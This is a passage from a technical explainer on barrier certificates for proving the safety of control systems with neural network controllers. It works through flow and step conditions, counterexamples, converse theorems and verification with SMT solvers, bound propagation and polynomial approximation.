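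The box enclosing the rotating square met the unsafe region, x₁ ≥ 10, at step 7. But the function B(x) = x₁² + x₂² − 4 proves that the system is safe forever. B is at most −2 on the square and at least 96 in the unsafe region, and rotation does not change its value, so the step condition holds.

This method requires finding a suitable function. That is easy for the rotation, because distance from the origin stays constant, but a loop with a large network has no such obvious candidate. The usual approach is to fix a template, such as all polynomials of degree 4 or all networks of a certain size, and search for suitable coefficients or weights. A failed search does not prove the system safe or unsafe, so the procedure of Tuncali and colleagues then ends without a conclusion.

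Oumer and colleagues give an example of how much the safety bound depends on the template. The state halves at each step and receives a small random disturbance. It starts between 2 and 2.3 and must avoid the range from 1.6 to 1.9. For random systems, a modified kind of barrier certificate gives a lower bound on the probability of staying safe. Here the bound is 0.6% with polynomials of degree 3, 10.8% with degree 6, and 38.9% with degree 10. The system is in fact almost certain to stay safe, because the first step takes the state to about 1.15 or less, and landing in the forbidden range would take a disturbance at least nine standard deviations above its mean.

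A certificate can exist even when every practical search for one fails. In discrete time, every safe system has a certificate B that is 0 on the reachable states and 1 everywhere else, but writing B down requires already knowing the reachable set. *Barrier Certificates Revisited* (2013) starts from the same principle, that B should be at most 0 on all reachable states and positive on all unsafe ones. No general method can check this directly, so researchers replace it with stronger conditions that they can check.

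For continuous time, Prajna proved that a safe system has a continuously differentiable certificate under some technical assumptions. One assumption is that some function strictly decreases along every trajectory in the region under study, which rules out equilibria there. The theorem does not limit how complicated the certificate may have to be.

### How it differs from a Lyapunov function

Control engineers have long used a similar function to prove stability. A Lyapunov function V is 0 at an equilibrium, positive at all other states nearby, and never increases along a trajectory. If one exists, trajectories that start close enough to the equilibrium stay close to it. If V strictly decreases everywhere except at the equilibrium, they also converge to it.

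Stability and safety are separate properties. In the running example, V(x) = x² strictly decreases wherever 0 < |x| < 2.985, so a state that starts at 2.5 converges to 0, but it passes through the unsafe state 2 on the way. In Prajna's two-dimensional example, trajectories never enter the unsafe disc, but some that start near the right-hand edge of the initial disc diverge to infinity. The course notes *Barrier certificates* recompute this example, and one of their simulations stops after about 4.4 time units with a warning that the solution may be unstable.

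A Lyapunov function V can still be used to build a barrier certificate. Since V never increases along trajectories, each of its sublevel sets that lies within the region and does not touch the region's edge is forward invariant. Subtracting a suitable constant from V then gives a barrier certificate, such as x² − 2.25. Tuncali and colleagues do this for their car by first looking for a positive function that decreases along trajectories, then choosing a level whose ellipse contains all the starting states and no unsafe ones. But Ames and colleagues consider the Lyapunov conditions "overly strong" for safety, because they make every level a barrier when one is enough. A barrier certificate also doesn't require the system to have an equilibrium.

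### How it differs from a control barrier function

A control barrier function applies to a plant whose input is still open. With the signs used here, it is a function B for which every state in the sublevel set has at least one available input u that satisfies

∇B(x) · f(x, u) ≤ α(−B(x))

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. B may rise while it is well below 0, but the permitted rate shrinks as B approaches 0, and at 0 no rise is allowed.

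Engineers can enforce this inequality while the system runs by using a program called a safety filter, which replaces any proposed input that violates the inequality with the closest input that satisfies it. For the plant in the running example, ẋ = x + u, with B(x) = x² − 2.25 and α(s) = s, the inequality holds at x = 1.4 for every input up to about −1.30. The network outputs −2.66 there, so the filter does not change it. If a badly trained network proposed 0, the filter would apply about −1.30 instead.

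A barrier certificate's conditions apply to the output the network actually computes at each state, so engineers can check them before deployment and run the controller unchanged. If the badly trained network also output 0 at x = 1.5, the state would move outwards through the barrier, so x² − 2.25 would not be a valid certificate for that network, though one with its zero level elsewhere might still exist. With a filter, x² − 2.25 could still guarantee safety, but the guarantee would apply to the network and filter together, and the filter would have to find a suitable input in every control cycle.

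## The conditions a valid certificate must satisfy

The continuous-time theorem requires the Lie derivative of B to be strictly negative wherever B is 0. Other flow conditions also guarantee safety, but they differ in which states a verifier has to check and in how easily an optimiser can search for B. Some conditions that look just as reasonable do not guarantee safety.

### A zero derivative on the zero level

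Requiring ∇B(x) · f(x, π(x)) ≤ 0 only where B(x) = 0 does not guarantee safety. Prajna gives a counterexample in which the state follows ẋ = 1, starts at −1 or below, and must never reach 1 or above. The proposed certificate, B(x) = x³, is negative on the initial set and positive on the unsafe set. Its only zero is at x = 0, where the Lie derivative, 3x², is also 0. All three conditions therefore hold, yet a state that starts at −1 reaches the unsafe set after two time units.

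The gradient of B(x) = x³ is 0 at x = 0, so the Lie derivative there is 0 for any velocity, and the non-strict inequality does not restrict the direction of motion. A strict inequality rejects this B, but it also rejects some good barriers that trajectories run along. For example, a state that starts in the disc of radius 2 and circles the origin never leaves the disc, but x₁² + x₂² − 4 has a Lie derivative of 0 on the disc's edge.

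Another repair keeps the "at most 0" and requires the gradient to be non-zero at every state where B = 0. Nagumo's theorem then applies. This version needs a closed loop that is at least locally Lipschitz, as another of Prajna's examples shows. In that example, the system ẋ = x^(1/3) starts at 0, and B(x) = x. The gradient is 1 and the Lie derivative at 0 is 0, so the conditions hold. But x^(1/3) is infinitely steep at 0, and the system can either stay there or leave along x = (2t/3)^(3/2). Networks with tanh or ReLU activations do not cause this problem, though a plant with a root of a state variable in its equations can.

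The inequality can also cover more states than the zero level set. Maghenem and Sanfelice state in *On the Converse Safety Problem for Differential Inclusions* that it is enough for B not to increase along trajectories in a band just outside the sublevel set, however thin the band is. Along any trajectory that left the set, B would have to rise from 0 to a positive value inside this band. With B = x³ and ẋ = 1, trajectories do leave the set x ≤ 0, and the test correctly fails because the Lie derivative is positive at every x > 0.

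Checking a derivative condition in a band just inside the boundary of the sublevel set B ≤ 0 is not enough to prove safety. Konda, Ames and Coogan show this in *Characterizing Safety* with the inequality that defines a control barrier function, ∇B · f ≤ α(−B). For the system ẋ = 1 and α(s) = 3s^(2/3), which is increasing and 0 at 0, B = x³ satisfies the inequality with equality at every x ≤ 0, but the state still leaves the set. If the inequality is checked only inside the sublevel set, B must therefore also have a non-zero gradient on the set's boundary.

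The founding papers mostly require the Lie derivative to be at most 0 throughout a region, not just on the barrier function's zero level set. Prajna and Rantzer (2005), in *On the Necessity of Barrier Certificates*, restate the 2004 method of Prajna and Jadbabaie with this condition at every state under study. Maghenem and Sanfelice (2019), in *Characterization of Safety and Conditional Invariance for Nonlinear Systems*, attribute the same condition to the 2007 paper by Prajna, Jadbabaie and Pappas, *A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates*. If the condition is checked only on the zero level set, a derivative of zero is no longer harmless, and the certificate may not prove safety. Prajna's thesis contains the whole-region condition, the strict condition on the zero level set and, in an appendix, the version with a non-zero gradient. Konda and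 colleagues trace the x³ example back to the 2004 paper.

### Conditions over a whole region

The whole-region condition is

∇B(x) · f(x, π(x)) ≤ 0 for every x in the region X

Along a trajectory in X, the derivative of B is never positive, so by the mean value theorem B never rises above its initial value. That value is at most 0, so B never becomes positive.

This condition has the advantage of being convex. Every inequality is linear in B, so if two functions satisfy this condition and the sign conditions on the initial and unsafe sets, their average does too. An optimiser can then search for the coefficients of B without getting stuck in a local optimum.

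The strict condition on the zero level lacks this property because the states to check depend on B itself. In the running example, the state moves towards 0 from everywhere between 0 and 2.985. Suppose one certificate crosses 0 at x = 1.2, rises to 10 at x = 1.3, drops to 1 at x = 1.6, and stays positive after that. Another is −5 up to x = 1.7 and becomes positive before x = 2. Both are valid if they are symmetric about 0. Their average is 2.5 at x = 1.3 and −2 at x = 1.6, so it crosses 0 in between. As a state moving towards 0 passes this crossing, the average changes from negative to positive, which violates the flow condition.

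The whole-region condition gives convexity but is stricter than the zero-level condition. It forbids B from rising anywhere in X, even deep inside the safe set, where a rise would be harmless. In one of Prajna's examples, the system has three state variables, a controller that switches on and off, and an unknown disturbance. Prajna started with disturbances up to 0.005 in size and found a polynomial of degree 4 that satisfied the whole-region condition. The same polynomial satisfies the zero-level condition for disturbances up to 0.625.

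The exponential condition gives back some of this freedom and stays convex. For a constant λ, chosen in advance, it requires

∇B(x) · f(x, π(x)) ≤ λB(x) for every x in X

To see why this is sound, let b(t) be the value of B along a trajectory, so that the condition becomes ḃ ≤ λb. The derivative of e^(−λt)b(t) is e^(−λt)(ḃ − λb), which is at most 0. Hence b(t) ≤ b(0)e^(λt), and since b(0) is at most 0, so is b(t). This is a comparison argument, because the bound b(0)e^(λt) is the solution of v̇ = λv that starts from b(0).

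At the barrier, λB is 0, so the choice of λ makes no difference. Away from it, a negative λ lets B rise where it is negative but forces it to fall where it is positive. A positive λ does the opposite. Making λ more negative therefore makes the condition easier to satisfy inside the sublevel set but harder outside it, and X normally includes states on both sides. *Exponential-Condition-Based Barrier Certificate Generation for Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems* recommends negative values as less conservative than λ = 0, and the more negative the better, but this is true only inside the sublevel set.

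For the running example with B(x) = x² − 2.25, the Lie derivative is 2x² − 6x tanh(x). The table shows where the inequality holds.

| λ | Sizes of x for which the inequality holds |
|---|---|
| −5 | 0 to 1.73 |
| −1 | 0 to 2.28 |
| 0 | 0 to 2.98 |
| 1 | 0.75 to 5.59 |

The safe states have magnitudes up to 2, so B satisfies the condition at all of them with λ = −1 or λ = 0. With λ = −5, the condition fails outside the barrier, where B would have to decrease faster than it does. With λ = 1, it fails near the centre. At x = 0 the state is at rest, so the Lie derivative is 0, which is greater than λB = −2.25.

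Positive values of λ can still be useful. In an example from Konda and colleagues, the state follows ẋ = x and must stay at 0 or above. With B(x) = −x, the Lie derivative is also −x, so the condition becomes B ≤ λB. This holds for both positive and negative B only if λ = 1.

Konda and colleagues also work out how weak such a condition can be by replacing λB with a general function g(B). The comparison argument still works if no solution of v̇ = g(v) that starts at v = 0 ever becomes positive. If g is Lipschitz near 0, g(0) ≤ 0 is enough. The x³ example has a Lie derivative of 3x², which is 3B^(2/3), so g(v) = 3v^(2/3). Here g(0) = 0, but g is infinitely steep at 0, and v̇ = 3v^(2/3) has the solution v = t³ as well as v = 0. Since t³ becomes positive, the example fails the condition.

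They also prove that checking a whole region need not rule out any barrier that passes the zero-level test. Suppose that the closed loop is locally Lipschitz, that B is twice continuously differentiable with a non-zero gradient on its zero level, and that the states where B lies between −δ and δ form a compact set for every δ. If the sublevel set is forward invariant, then some Lipschitz g with g(0) ≤ 0 makes the inequality hold everywhere. However, the right g depends on B, so this result gives no way to choose λ before an optimiser has found B.

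### The region has to contain the trajectories

No value of λ makes x² − 2.25 satisfy the condition on the entire line. With λ = 0, the condition fails beyond 2.985, where the state moves outwards. With a negative λ, it fails at 2.985, where the state is at rest and B is positive. With a positive λ, it fails at 0. A verifier must therefore restrict the check to a region X, and many tools need a bounded region anyway.

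The restriction limits the theorem to trajectories that stay in X. Prajna's definition of safety explicitly counts a trajectory as unsafe only if it stays in X until it reaches the unsafe set. A certificate can therefore be formally valid even if the system can reach the unsafe set by leaving X and coming back.

For example, let the state circle the origin anticlockwise, with ẋ₁ = −x₂ and ẋ₂ = x₁. The state starts at (1, 0) and must never reach (−1, 0). Let X be the lower half-plane, x₂ ≤ 0, and let B(x) = −x₁. B is −1 at the start and 1 at the unsafe state, and its Lie derivative is x₂, which is at most 0 throughout X. Every condition therefore holds on X, but the state leaves X immediately, follows the top half of the circle, and re-enters X at the unsafe state.

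The gap closes if the part of the sublevel set that lies in X is compact (closed and bounded) and does not touch the edge of X. A trajectory that starts in this set would have to leave it while still in X, where the flow condition prevents B from becoming positive. Because the set is bounded, the trajectory also continues forever. In the circling example, the sublevel set is the lower right quarter of the plane, which is unbounded and touches the edge of X.

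The easiest way to meet this requirement is to choose a bounded X and treat its boundary and everything outside it as unsafe, so that B must be positive there. Engineers often have another reason to do this, since they may not trust the plant model outside X. In the running example, X can be the interval from −2 to 2. Its end points are already unsafe, and the sublevel set from −1.5 to 1.5 lies well inside it. The proof then doesn't depend on what the system does beyond 2.985.

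### Step conditions

In discrete time, an inductive proof requires at least that B(x⁺) ≤ 0 whenever B(x) ≤ 0. This requirement is not convex, for the same reason that the zero-level condition is not. The usual step condition, B(x⁺) ≤ λB(x) with a fixed λ ≥ 0, is convex and implies this requirement.

The exact conditions vary between papers. *Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems* (Zhi, Wang et al., 2024) imposes the inequality on every state, including the unsafe ones, with 0 ≤ λ < 1. It also assumes that the state never leaves a compact region. Without such an assumption, B must be positive everywhere outside the region, not only on its edge, because the state of a discrete-time system can jump over the edge in one step.

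The choice of λ matters here too. With λ = 1, B may never rise. With λ = 0, every state to which the condition applies must land in the sublevel set in one step. Consider the map

x⁺ = 3x − 6 tanh(x)

This is the running example moved forward by one straight step of length 2 along its velocity. As before, the state starts between −1 and 1, and its absolute value must stay below 2.

The continuous-time certificate, x² − 2.25, fails because the state jumps from x = 1 to −1.57, where B is about 0.21. In continuous time the state would have moved smoothly towards 0, but the long step overshoots it.

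The slightly wider barrier B(x) = x² − 2.56, whose zero level is at |x| = 1.6, satisfies the step condition with λ = 0. For |x| < 2, the largest |x⁺| is about 1.5985, at |x| = 0.88, so every safe state lands inside the barrier. The same function fails with λ = 1 because the map pushes small states outwards. From 0.5, for example, the state jumps to −1.27, and B rises from −2.31 to −0.94. Any λ above about 0.003 fails, because a state at 0.88, where B is −1.78, lands almost on the barrier, where B is close to zero. An optimiser that fixed λ at 0.5 would therefore reject this valid certificate.

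Proofs by k-induction relax the step condition further. Instead of a guarantee from one state to the next, they need the following:

- B is at most 0 for the first k states of every trajectory that starts in X₀.
- Whenever B is at most 0 for k states in a row, it is at most 0 for the next one.

B must also be positive on the unsafe set, as usual. The induction hypothesis covers the last k states, so k = 1 is ordinary induction.

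Suppose the state has two coordinates, with x₁⁺ = x₂ and x₂⁺ = 0.5x₁. Both start between −1 and 1, and the size of x₁ must stay below 2. The function B(x) = x₁² − 1 fails the one-step test because it does not restrict x₂. For instance, the state (0, 5) has B = −1, but its successor has x₁ = 5. The function works with k = 2 because the first two values of x₁ are the starting values of the two coordinates, which have size at most 1, and each later value is half the value two steps earlier. A one-step certificate would have to involve both coordinates.

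k-induction cannot rescue a function that is positive on a state the system actually reaches, as x² − 2.25 is at −1.57. It also makes each check harder, since the formula now contains several successive evaluations of the network. The simpler certificates can still outweigh this cost. On four systems with neural network controllers, Zhi and colleagues found that their k-inductive conditions reduced the verification overhead by 25% on average.

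### What happens between samples

A discrete certificate is a proof about the map, so it can mislead when the map is a poor model of the plant, as the running example showed with a step of 1.3. With a step of 2, a controller that held its input constant throughout the step would send the state from 1 to about −7.2, whereas the map gives −1.57, so the certificate x² − 2.56 does not prove that plant safe.

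Even an exact map describes the state only at the sampling instants. For example, if the state goes round a circle once per second and the controller reads it once per second, the exact map sends every state to itself, so every function satisfies the step condition with λ = 1. A certificate can then separate the starting point from an unsafe set on the far side of the circle, even though the state passes through that set every second.

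To cover the motion between readings, a proof needs a bound on how far the state can travel in one sampling period. For the running example with a hold of 0.1 time units, B(x) = x² − 2.25 guarantees that every reading lies between −1.5 and 1.5. The held input then has size at most 2.72, so the speed is below 4.72 while |x| is below 2. At that speed, the state needs at least 0.105 time units to travel the distance of 0.5 to the unsafe set, and the sampling period is shorter than that. If the margin were too small for this crude estimate, an engineer could use a reachability tool to enclose the motion over one period, starting from the whole sublevel set. One period is enough because the step condition guarantees that the next reading is in the set again.

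### Certificates with kinks

A neural barrier certificate is a function B that is itself a neural network. B is smooth if it uses tanh activations, but with ReLU activations it is piecewise linear and has no gradient at the kinks where the pieces meet. This is a problem because the proof applies the chain rule to B at the state where a trajectory reaches the zero level, and that state may lie on a kink. Kinks in the controller π are harmless because the proof does not differentiate π.

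Checking the flow condition everywhere except at kinks can accept an invalid certificate, even though kinks take up no volume. For example, B(x) = x + max(x, 0) has slope 1 below 0 and slope 2 above, and its only zero is at the kink, x = 0. A tool that checked the flow condition only where the gradient exists would have no state to check on the zero level, so it would accept B for any system, including ẋ = 1.

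Nagumo's original condition avoids gradients by referring to the set K = {x : B(x) ≤ 0} instead of the function. At a boundary state x, it looks at which directions v lead out of K. A direction belongs to the tangent cone of K at x if

lim inf (as h → 0⁺) of dist(x + hv, K) / h = 0

Here dist is the distance from a point to the set. The formula means that a short move along v may leave K, but only by a distance that can be made negligible compared with the length of the move. Nagumo's theorem requires the velocity at each boundary state of K to lie in the tangent cone at that state.

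Where B is smooth and its gradient is non-zero, the tangent cone is the half-space ∇B · v ≤ 0, and the condition reduces to the usual inequality. In the example with the kink, K is the set x ≤ 0, and its tangent cone at 0 contains only the velocities v ≤ 0. This excludes the velocity 1, so the test correctly rejects the certificate.

At a corner, the tangent cone is narrower than a half-space. The function B(x) = |x₁| + |x₂| − 1 is a small ReLU network, since |x| = max(x, 0) + max(−x, 0). The set where B ≤ 0 is a diamond with a corner at (1, 0), where pieces with gradients (1, 1) and (1, −1) meet. The tangent cone at that corner contains the velocities with v₁ + v₂ ≤ 0 and v₁ − v₂ ≤ 0. A velocity of (−0.5, 1) satisfies the second inequality but not the first, so it carries the state out of the diamond through its upper right side. A verifier that tested only the piece with gradient (1, −1)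 would miss this violation.

Tangent cones of complicated sets can be hard to compute. Maghenem and Sanfelice describe an alternative that works for any locally Lipschitz B, including every ReLU network. It uses the Clarke generalised gradient, which at a kink consists of all limits of nearby gradients and all weighted averages of those limits. B cannot increase along trajectories if ζ · f(x, π(x)) ≤ 0 for every vector ζ in the Clarke gradient, at every state in a band just outside K. For a ReLU network, the limits are the gradients of the linear pieces that meet at the kink. The inequality is linear in ζ, so if it holds for these gradients, it also holds for their averages. It is therefore enough to check one inequality per piece, though a large network can have an enormous number of pieces.

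### Does every safe system have a certificate?

Prajna and Rantzer consider a system with four states. State 1 is the initial state and state 4 is unsafe. The system can move from 1 to 2, from 2 to 3, and from 2 to 4. A certificate assigns a number Bᵢ to each state i so that no move increases the number and B₄ is greater than B₁. The moves require B₂ ≤ B₁, B₃ ≤ B₂ and B₄ ≤ B₂. The first and third inequalities imply B₄ ≤ B₁, so no certificate exists. The system is indeed unsafe, since it can go from 1 to 2 to 4.

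If the last arrow instead runs from 4 to 2, its inequality becomes B₂ ≤ B₄. Setting B₁ = B₂ = B₃ = 0 and B₄ = 1 then gives a certificate, and no path leads from 1 to 4.

Finding the largest possible B₄ − B₁ is a linear program. Its dual is the problem of sending one unit of flow along the arrows from state 1 to state 4. Linear programming duality guarantees that either a certificate or such a flow exists, and any such flow contains an unsafe path. A finite system like this one is therefore safe exactly when it has a certificate.

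Prajna and Rantzer extend the argument to ẋ = f(x), where the flow becomes a density over the state space. This gives the converse theorem that also appears in Prajna's thesis. The theorem holds for a continuously differentiable f and compact sets X, X₀ and Xᵤ, and its B satisfies the whole-region condition on X. It also assumes a function that strictly decreases everywhere in X, because without one the dual problem could produce a density that only circulates, for instance around a closed orbit, and carries nothing from X₀ to Xᵤ. Failure to find a certificate would then not imply that an unsafe trajectory exists.

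The assumption rules out closed orbits in X as well as equilibria. It holds if there is a time by which every trajectory from X has moved some distance outside X, but a controller is usually meant to keep the state near a target. Prajna and Rantzer suggest cutting a neighbourhood of the equilibrium out of X. This works if the neighbourhood does not overlap X₀ or Xᵤ and trajectories either never leave it or never enter it. In the running example, the equilibrium at 0 lies in the initial set, so any neighbourhood of it overlaps X₀ and the theorem does not apply, even though x² − 2.25 is a certificate.

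The 2019 paper by Maghenem and Sanfelice contains a similar case, ẋ₁ = −10x₂ and ẋ₂ = x₁. The system starts in the unit disc and must keep x₂ at 2 or below. Every trajectory except the one at rest is a closed ellipse, so no function can strictly decrease along them. B(x) = x₁²/10 + x₂² − 1 is still a certificate because it stays constant along every trajectory, is at most 0 on the disc, and is greater than 3 wherever x₂ is above 2.

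Maghenem and Sanfelice summarise a later theorem that replaces the decreasing function with a safety margin. It assumes a smooth system, a bounded set of safe states, and initial and unsafe sets whose closures do not overlap. Such a system has a certificate that strictly decreases on the zero level exactly when the system would stay safe if its velocity changed by some small amount ε in any direction. A system with this margin therefore has the strictest kind of certificate, even if it has equilibria.

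Without a margin, things can go wrong. In the counterexample that Maghenem and Sanfelice give, the state moves in the plane at distance r from the origin and angle θ, with

ṙ = ½r² sin²(1/r) and θ̇ = 1

The system starts at the origin and stays there, and every other state counts as unsafe. At the radii 1/π, 1/(2π), 1/(3π) and so on, ṙ = 0, so the state moves in a circle. Between neighbouring circles, it spirals slowly outwards.

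This system is safe, but no continuous B that never increases along trajectories can certify it. Such a B would be constant on each circle, because the state keeps returning to the same points. Trajectories spiral outwards from each circle to the next larger one, so B cannot be higher on the larger circle. The circles shrink to the origin, where B is at most 0, so by continuity B is at most 0 on all of them. But the circles are unsafe, so a certificate must be positive on them.

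However, the argument depends on the flow condition. The exponential condition with λ = 1 admits the certificate B = r². Its Lie derivative is r³ sin²(1/r), which never exceeds r², and B is 0 at the origin and positive everywhere else. B increases along the spirals, but too slowly for a trajectory on them to have started at the origin.

The same idea works for many other systems. Suppose the closed loop is Lipschitz over the whole state space with constant L. Let K be the closure of the reachable set, and let B(x) be the distance from x to K. The trajectory starting at the point of K nearest to x stays in K, and two trajectories can separate by at most a factor of e^(Lt) in time t. So b(t) ≤ e^(Lt)b(0), the same bound that the exponential condition gives with λ = L. If K contains no unsafe state, B is a certificate, though it may have kinks. Like the discrete-time certificate built from the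 reachable set, it is no help in practice.

A safe system has no continuous certificate if its reachable states come arbitrarily close to an unsafe one, though few engineers would call such a system safe in practice. For example, the system ẋ = −x, started at 1, approaches 0 but never reaches it, so it is safe if 0 is the only unsafe state. A continuous B that is at most 0 on all reachable states must also be at most 0 at 0, which violates the condition that B be positive on unsafe states, whatever flow condition is used.

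Maghenem and Sanfelice cover these cases by letting the barrier depend on time. They define B(t, x) as the smallest distance between X₀ and any state that the system passed through in the last t time units on its way to x. If X₀ is closed, the closed loop is locally Lipschitz and every trajectory exists for all time, then the system is safe exactly when it has a locally Lipschitz time-varying barrier. For ẋ = −x, a system that is at 0 now has always been there, so B(t, 0) is 1 for every t. However, a verifier must now check the conditions for every t as well as every x, and computing B from its formula requires running the system backwards.

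A search can also fail simply because the template is too small, as Zhi and colleagues point out. Suppose the template in the running example is B(x) = ax + b. Its value at 0 is the average of its values at −2 and 2, so it cannot be positive at both of those unsafe states and at most 0 at the initial state between them. No choice of a and b works, although the system is safe and adding a square term is enough to prove it.

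## Checking the conditions with a neural network in the loop

A candidate B is a certificate only if its inequalities hold at every state they cover. With the network substituted into the plant, the strict flow condition is

∇B(x) · f(x, π(x)) < 0 for every x with B(x) = 0

The sign conditions on the initial and unsafe sets do not involve the controller. To check the flow condition, verifiers usually search for a state that violates it:

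B(x) = 0 and ∇B(x) · f(x, π(x)) ≥ 0

The flow condition holds if no state satisfies both parts. A single state that satisfies both is enough to reject B, although the system may still be safe. In discrete time, a counterexample is a state outside Xᵤ with B(x⁺) > λB(x).

In the running example, B(x) = x² − 2.25 is zero at x = 1.5 and x = −1.5. The flow condition holds at x = 1.5 if tanh(1.5) is above 0.5. The true value is 0.905, so a loose bound on the network's output is enough. Several methods below rely on this kind of slack.

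With more state variables, the zero level contains infinitely many states, and the difficulty of checking them depends on whether the controller, B, or both are networks. If only the controller is a network and B is a simple polynomial, as in the car example of Tuncali and colleagues, the verifier has to bound the controller's output. If B is also a network, the verifier must bound B's gradient as well. Much recent work uses a network only for the certificate, and its results do not automatically carry over to neural controllers.

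### Why samples are not enough

Testing the inequality at many states can reveal a violation but cannot prove that none exists. Suppose the zero level is a circle of radius 1.5. Its circumference is about 9.42, so 1,000 evenly spaced test states are about 0.0094 apart. A few ReLU neurons can add a spike to the controller's output that pushes the state outwards along an arc only 0.001 long. If the spike's position is random, the test misses it about nine times in ten.

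Samples can support a proof if there is also a bound on how fast the Lie derivative changes between them. If the Lie derivative is −m at a sample and has Lipschitz constant L, it stays negative at every state closer than m/L to that sample. The samples must be dense enough for these neighbourhoods to cover the whole zero level set. The number required grows exponentially with dimension, and a grid with ten samples per coordinate already has a million samples in six dimensions.

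Sampling can still rule out bad candidates with little computation. *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses up to 5,000 sampled states to test each certificate that a language model proposes before attempting a proof. If a certificate passes, every condition must still be proved.

### SMT solvers

An SMT solver (short for satisfiability modulo theories) decides whether any values satisfy a logical formula with arithmetic. Its input here is the search for a violating state, written as one formula that contains the plant, B and all the weights of the network. There are several possible outcomes:

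- **unsat**: no state satisfies the formula, so the condition holds everywhere.
- **sat**: the solver has found a violating state and returns it.
- **δ-sat**: some state satisfies a slightly loosened version of the formula, which leaves the original question open.
- **timeout**: the solver has run out of time, which also settles nothing.

If the plant and B are polynomials and the controller uses ReLU activations, a solver such as Z3 can in principle decide exactly whether the barrier conditions hold. Each neuron adds two cases to the formula. Either its input v is at least 0 and it outputs v, or v is at most 0 and it outputs 0. Fifty neurons give up to 2⁵⁰ combinations of cases, although the solver can rule out many at once.

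Functions such as tanh and cosine require a different approach. The solver dReal handles them by working with boxes of states. For each box, it computes an interval containing all values of each expression, discards the box if these intervals show that no state in it can satisfy the formula, and otherwise splits it. Splitting has to stop eventually, so the user chooses a small tolerance δ. If a box remains that dReal could not discard, it returns δ-sat.

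Suppose the largest Lie derivative on the zero level is −0.0005, so the flow condition holds. With δ = 0.001, any Lie derivative of at least −0.001 satisfies the loosened formula, so the solver may return δ-sat even though B is valid. In the running example, the Lie derivative is −3.65 at both states, so this tolerance does not cause that problem.

Strict barrier conditions suit this kind of solver. If the Lie derivative is continuous and negative on the whole zero level, its maximum there on a bounded region is below 0, so the solver returns unsat when δ is small enough. Lyapunov conditions have no such margin, because the function and its Lie derivative are both 0 at the equilibrium. According to Cao and colleagues, tools often avoid this problem by not checking a neighbourhood of the equilibrium, which changes what they prove.

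The main weakness of SMT solvers is their running time, which can rise steeply with the size of the network and the number of state variables.

### Bound propagation with splitting

Bound propagation replaces the network with two linear functions of the state that enclose its output over a whole region. To compute them, the verifier finds one straight line above each activation function and one below it over the relevant range of inputs, then combines these lines layer by layer.

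In the running example, tanh lies above the straight line 0.482x between 0 and 2, where the line joins its values at those two points. At x = 1.5, this gives tanh(1.5) ≥ 0.723. This bound is well below the true value of 0.905 but above the required 0.5, so the flow condition holds at 1.5 and, by symmetry, at −1.5.

A cruder method keeps only an interval for each quantity. Between 0 and 2, tanh(x) is at least 0, so the method's upper bound on the velocity x − 3 tanh(x) is 2. The check is inconclusive, so the verifier splits the region in half. Between 0 and 1, B is negative, so there is no zero level to check. Between 1 and 2, tanh(x) is at least 0.761, so the velocity is at most 2 − 2.285 = −0.285, and the check succeeds after a single split.

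Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, apply this method to certificates that are themselves networks. With the signs used here, they check the inequality ∇B · f ≤ −B wherever B is at most 0, in these steps:

1. Divide the state space into simplices, which are triangles in two dimensions and tetrahedra in three.
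2. Compute linear bounds on B over each simplex.
3. Compute linear bounds on the gradient of B. By the chain rule, the gradient is a product of one matrix per layer.
4. Enclose the plant's velocity between linear functions, using a Taylor expansion and a bound on its error.
5. Combine these bounds into a linear bound on the whole inequality. A linear function on a simplex is largest at a corner, so checking the corners is enough.
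6. If the bounds prove the inequality, move on. If they prove a violation, reject B. Otherwise split the simplex along its longest edge and repeat.

Steps 3 and 5 involve products of two uncertain quantities, and a product is not linear. The remedy is a standard technique called McCormick relaxation. If a is at least a₀ and b is at least b₀, then (a − a₀)(b − b₀) ≥ 0, and therefore

ab ≥ a₀b + ab₀ − a₀b₀

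The right-hand side is linear in a and b. Similar inequalities use the upper ends of the ranges.

Vertovec and colleagues tested the method on six benchmarks with two to four state variables, using tanh networks and a desktop computer with one 6 GB graphics card. For comparison, they also ran dReal on the same trained networks. The table has one row per benchmark.

| Neurons in the hidden layers | Regions examined | Bound propagation | dReal |
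|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 64 | 1,432 | 1.7 s | 635 s |
| 64, 64 | 3,554 | 5.8 s | 1,820 s |
| 64, 64 | 25,446 | 25 s | timeout |
| 128, 256, 128 | 9,142 | 145 s | timeout |
| 64, 64, 8 | 4,608 | 5.9 s | not applicable |
| 64, 64 | 3,026,098 | 2,147 s | not applicable |

Bound propagation proved all six certificates valid, and it was more than 300 times faster than dReal on the two that both could handle. Checking time depends only partly on the size of the network. Four of the benchmarks use the same architecture, but their times range from 1.7 seconds to 36 minutes because they require very different numbers of regions. Most of the splitting happens where B or the inequality is close to 0. A certificate with little slack therefore takes longer to check, and each additional state variable further increases the time needed for fine splitting.

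None of the six benchmarks has a neural controller. Four have no control input, and for the other two the method checks only that a suitable input exists at each state, as for any control barrier function. Vertovec and colleagues point out that the same technique can bound a network inside the plant's equations, which is where a neural controller would appear. The verifier would then need bounds on two networks, and the errors in both bounds would use up the available slack.

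### Replacing the controller with a polynomial

A third approach removes the network from the problem before the check begins. The verifier chooses a polynomial p and proves that the controller's output never differs from it by more than some ε in the region X. The closed loop then becomes

ẋ = f(x, p(x) + w), with |w| ≤ ε

where w stands for the unknown approximation error. A barrier certificate that works for every such w also works for the network. Sha, Chen and colleagues took this approach in *Synthesizing Barrier Certificates of Neural Network Controlled Continuous Systems via Approximations* (2021).

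If the plant and B are also polynomials, sum-of-squares programming can carry out the check. It proves that a polynomial is never negative by writing it as a sum of squares of other polynomials. Standard solvers can find suitable squares by solving a convex optimisation problem over a matrix of coefficients.

The running example needs only a straight line. For |x| ≤ 2, the controller −3 tanh(x) stays within 0.61 of −1.75x. The closed loop becomes ẋ = −0.75x + w with |w| ≤ 0.61, and the Lie derivative of B(x) = x² − 2.25 is −1.5x² + 2xw. The flow condition therefore requires 1.5x² − 2xw to be positive wherever B is 0. The proof is a single identity:

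1.5x² − 2xw = (x − w)² + 0.5B(x) + (0.61² − w²) + 0.7529

On the zero level, 0.5B(x) is 0. The square is never negative, and neither is 0.61² − w² for the allowed values of w, so the whole expression is at least 0.7529. Anyone can check the identity by multiplying it out, without knowing how a solver found it.

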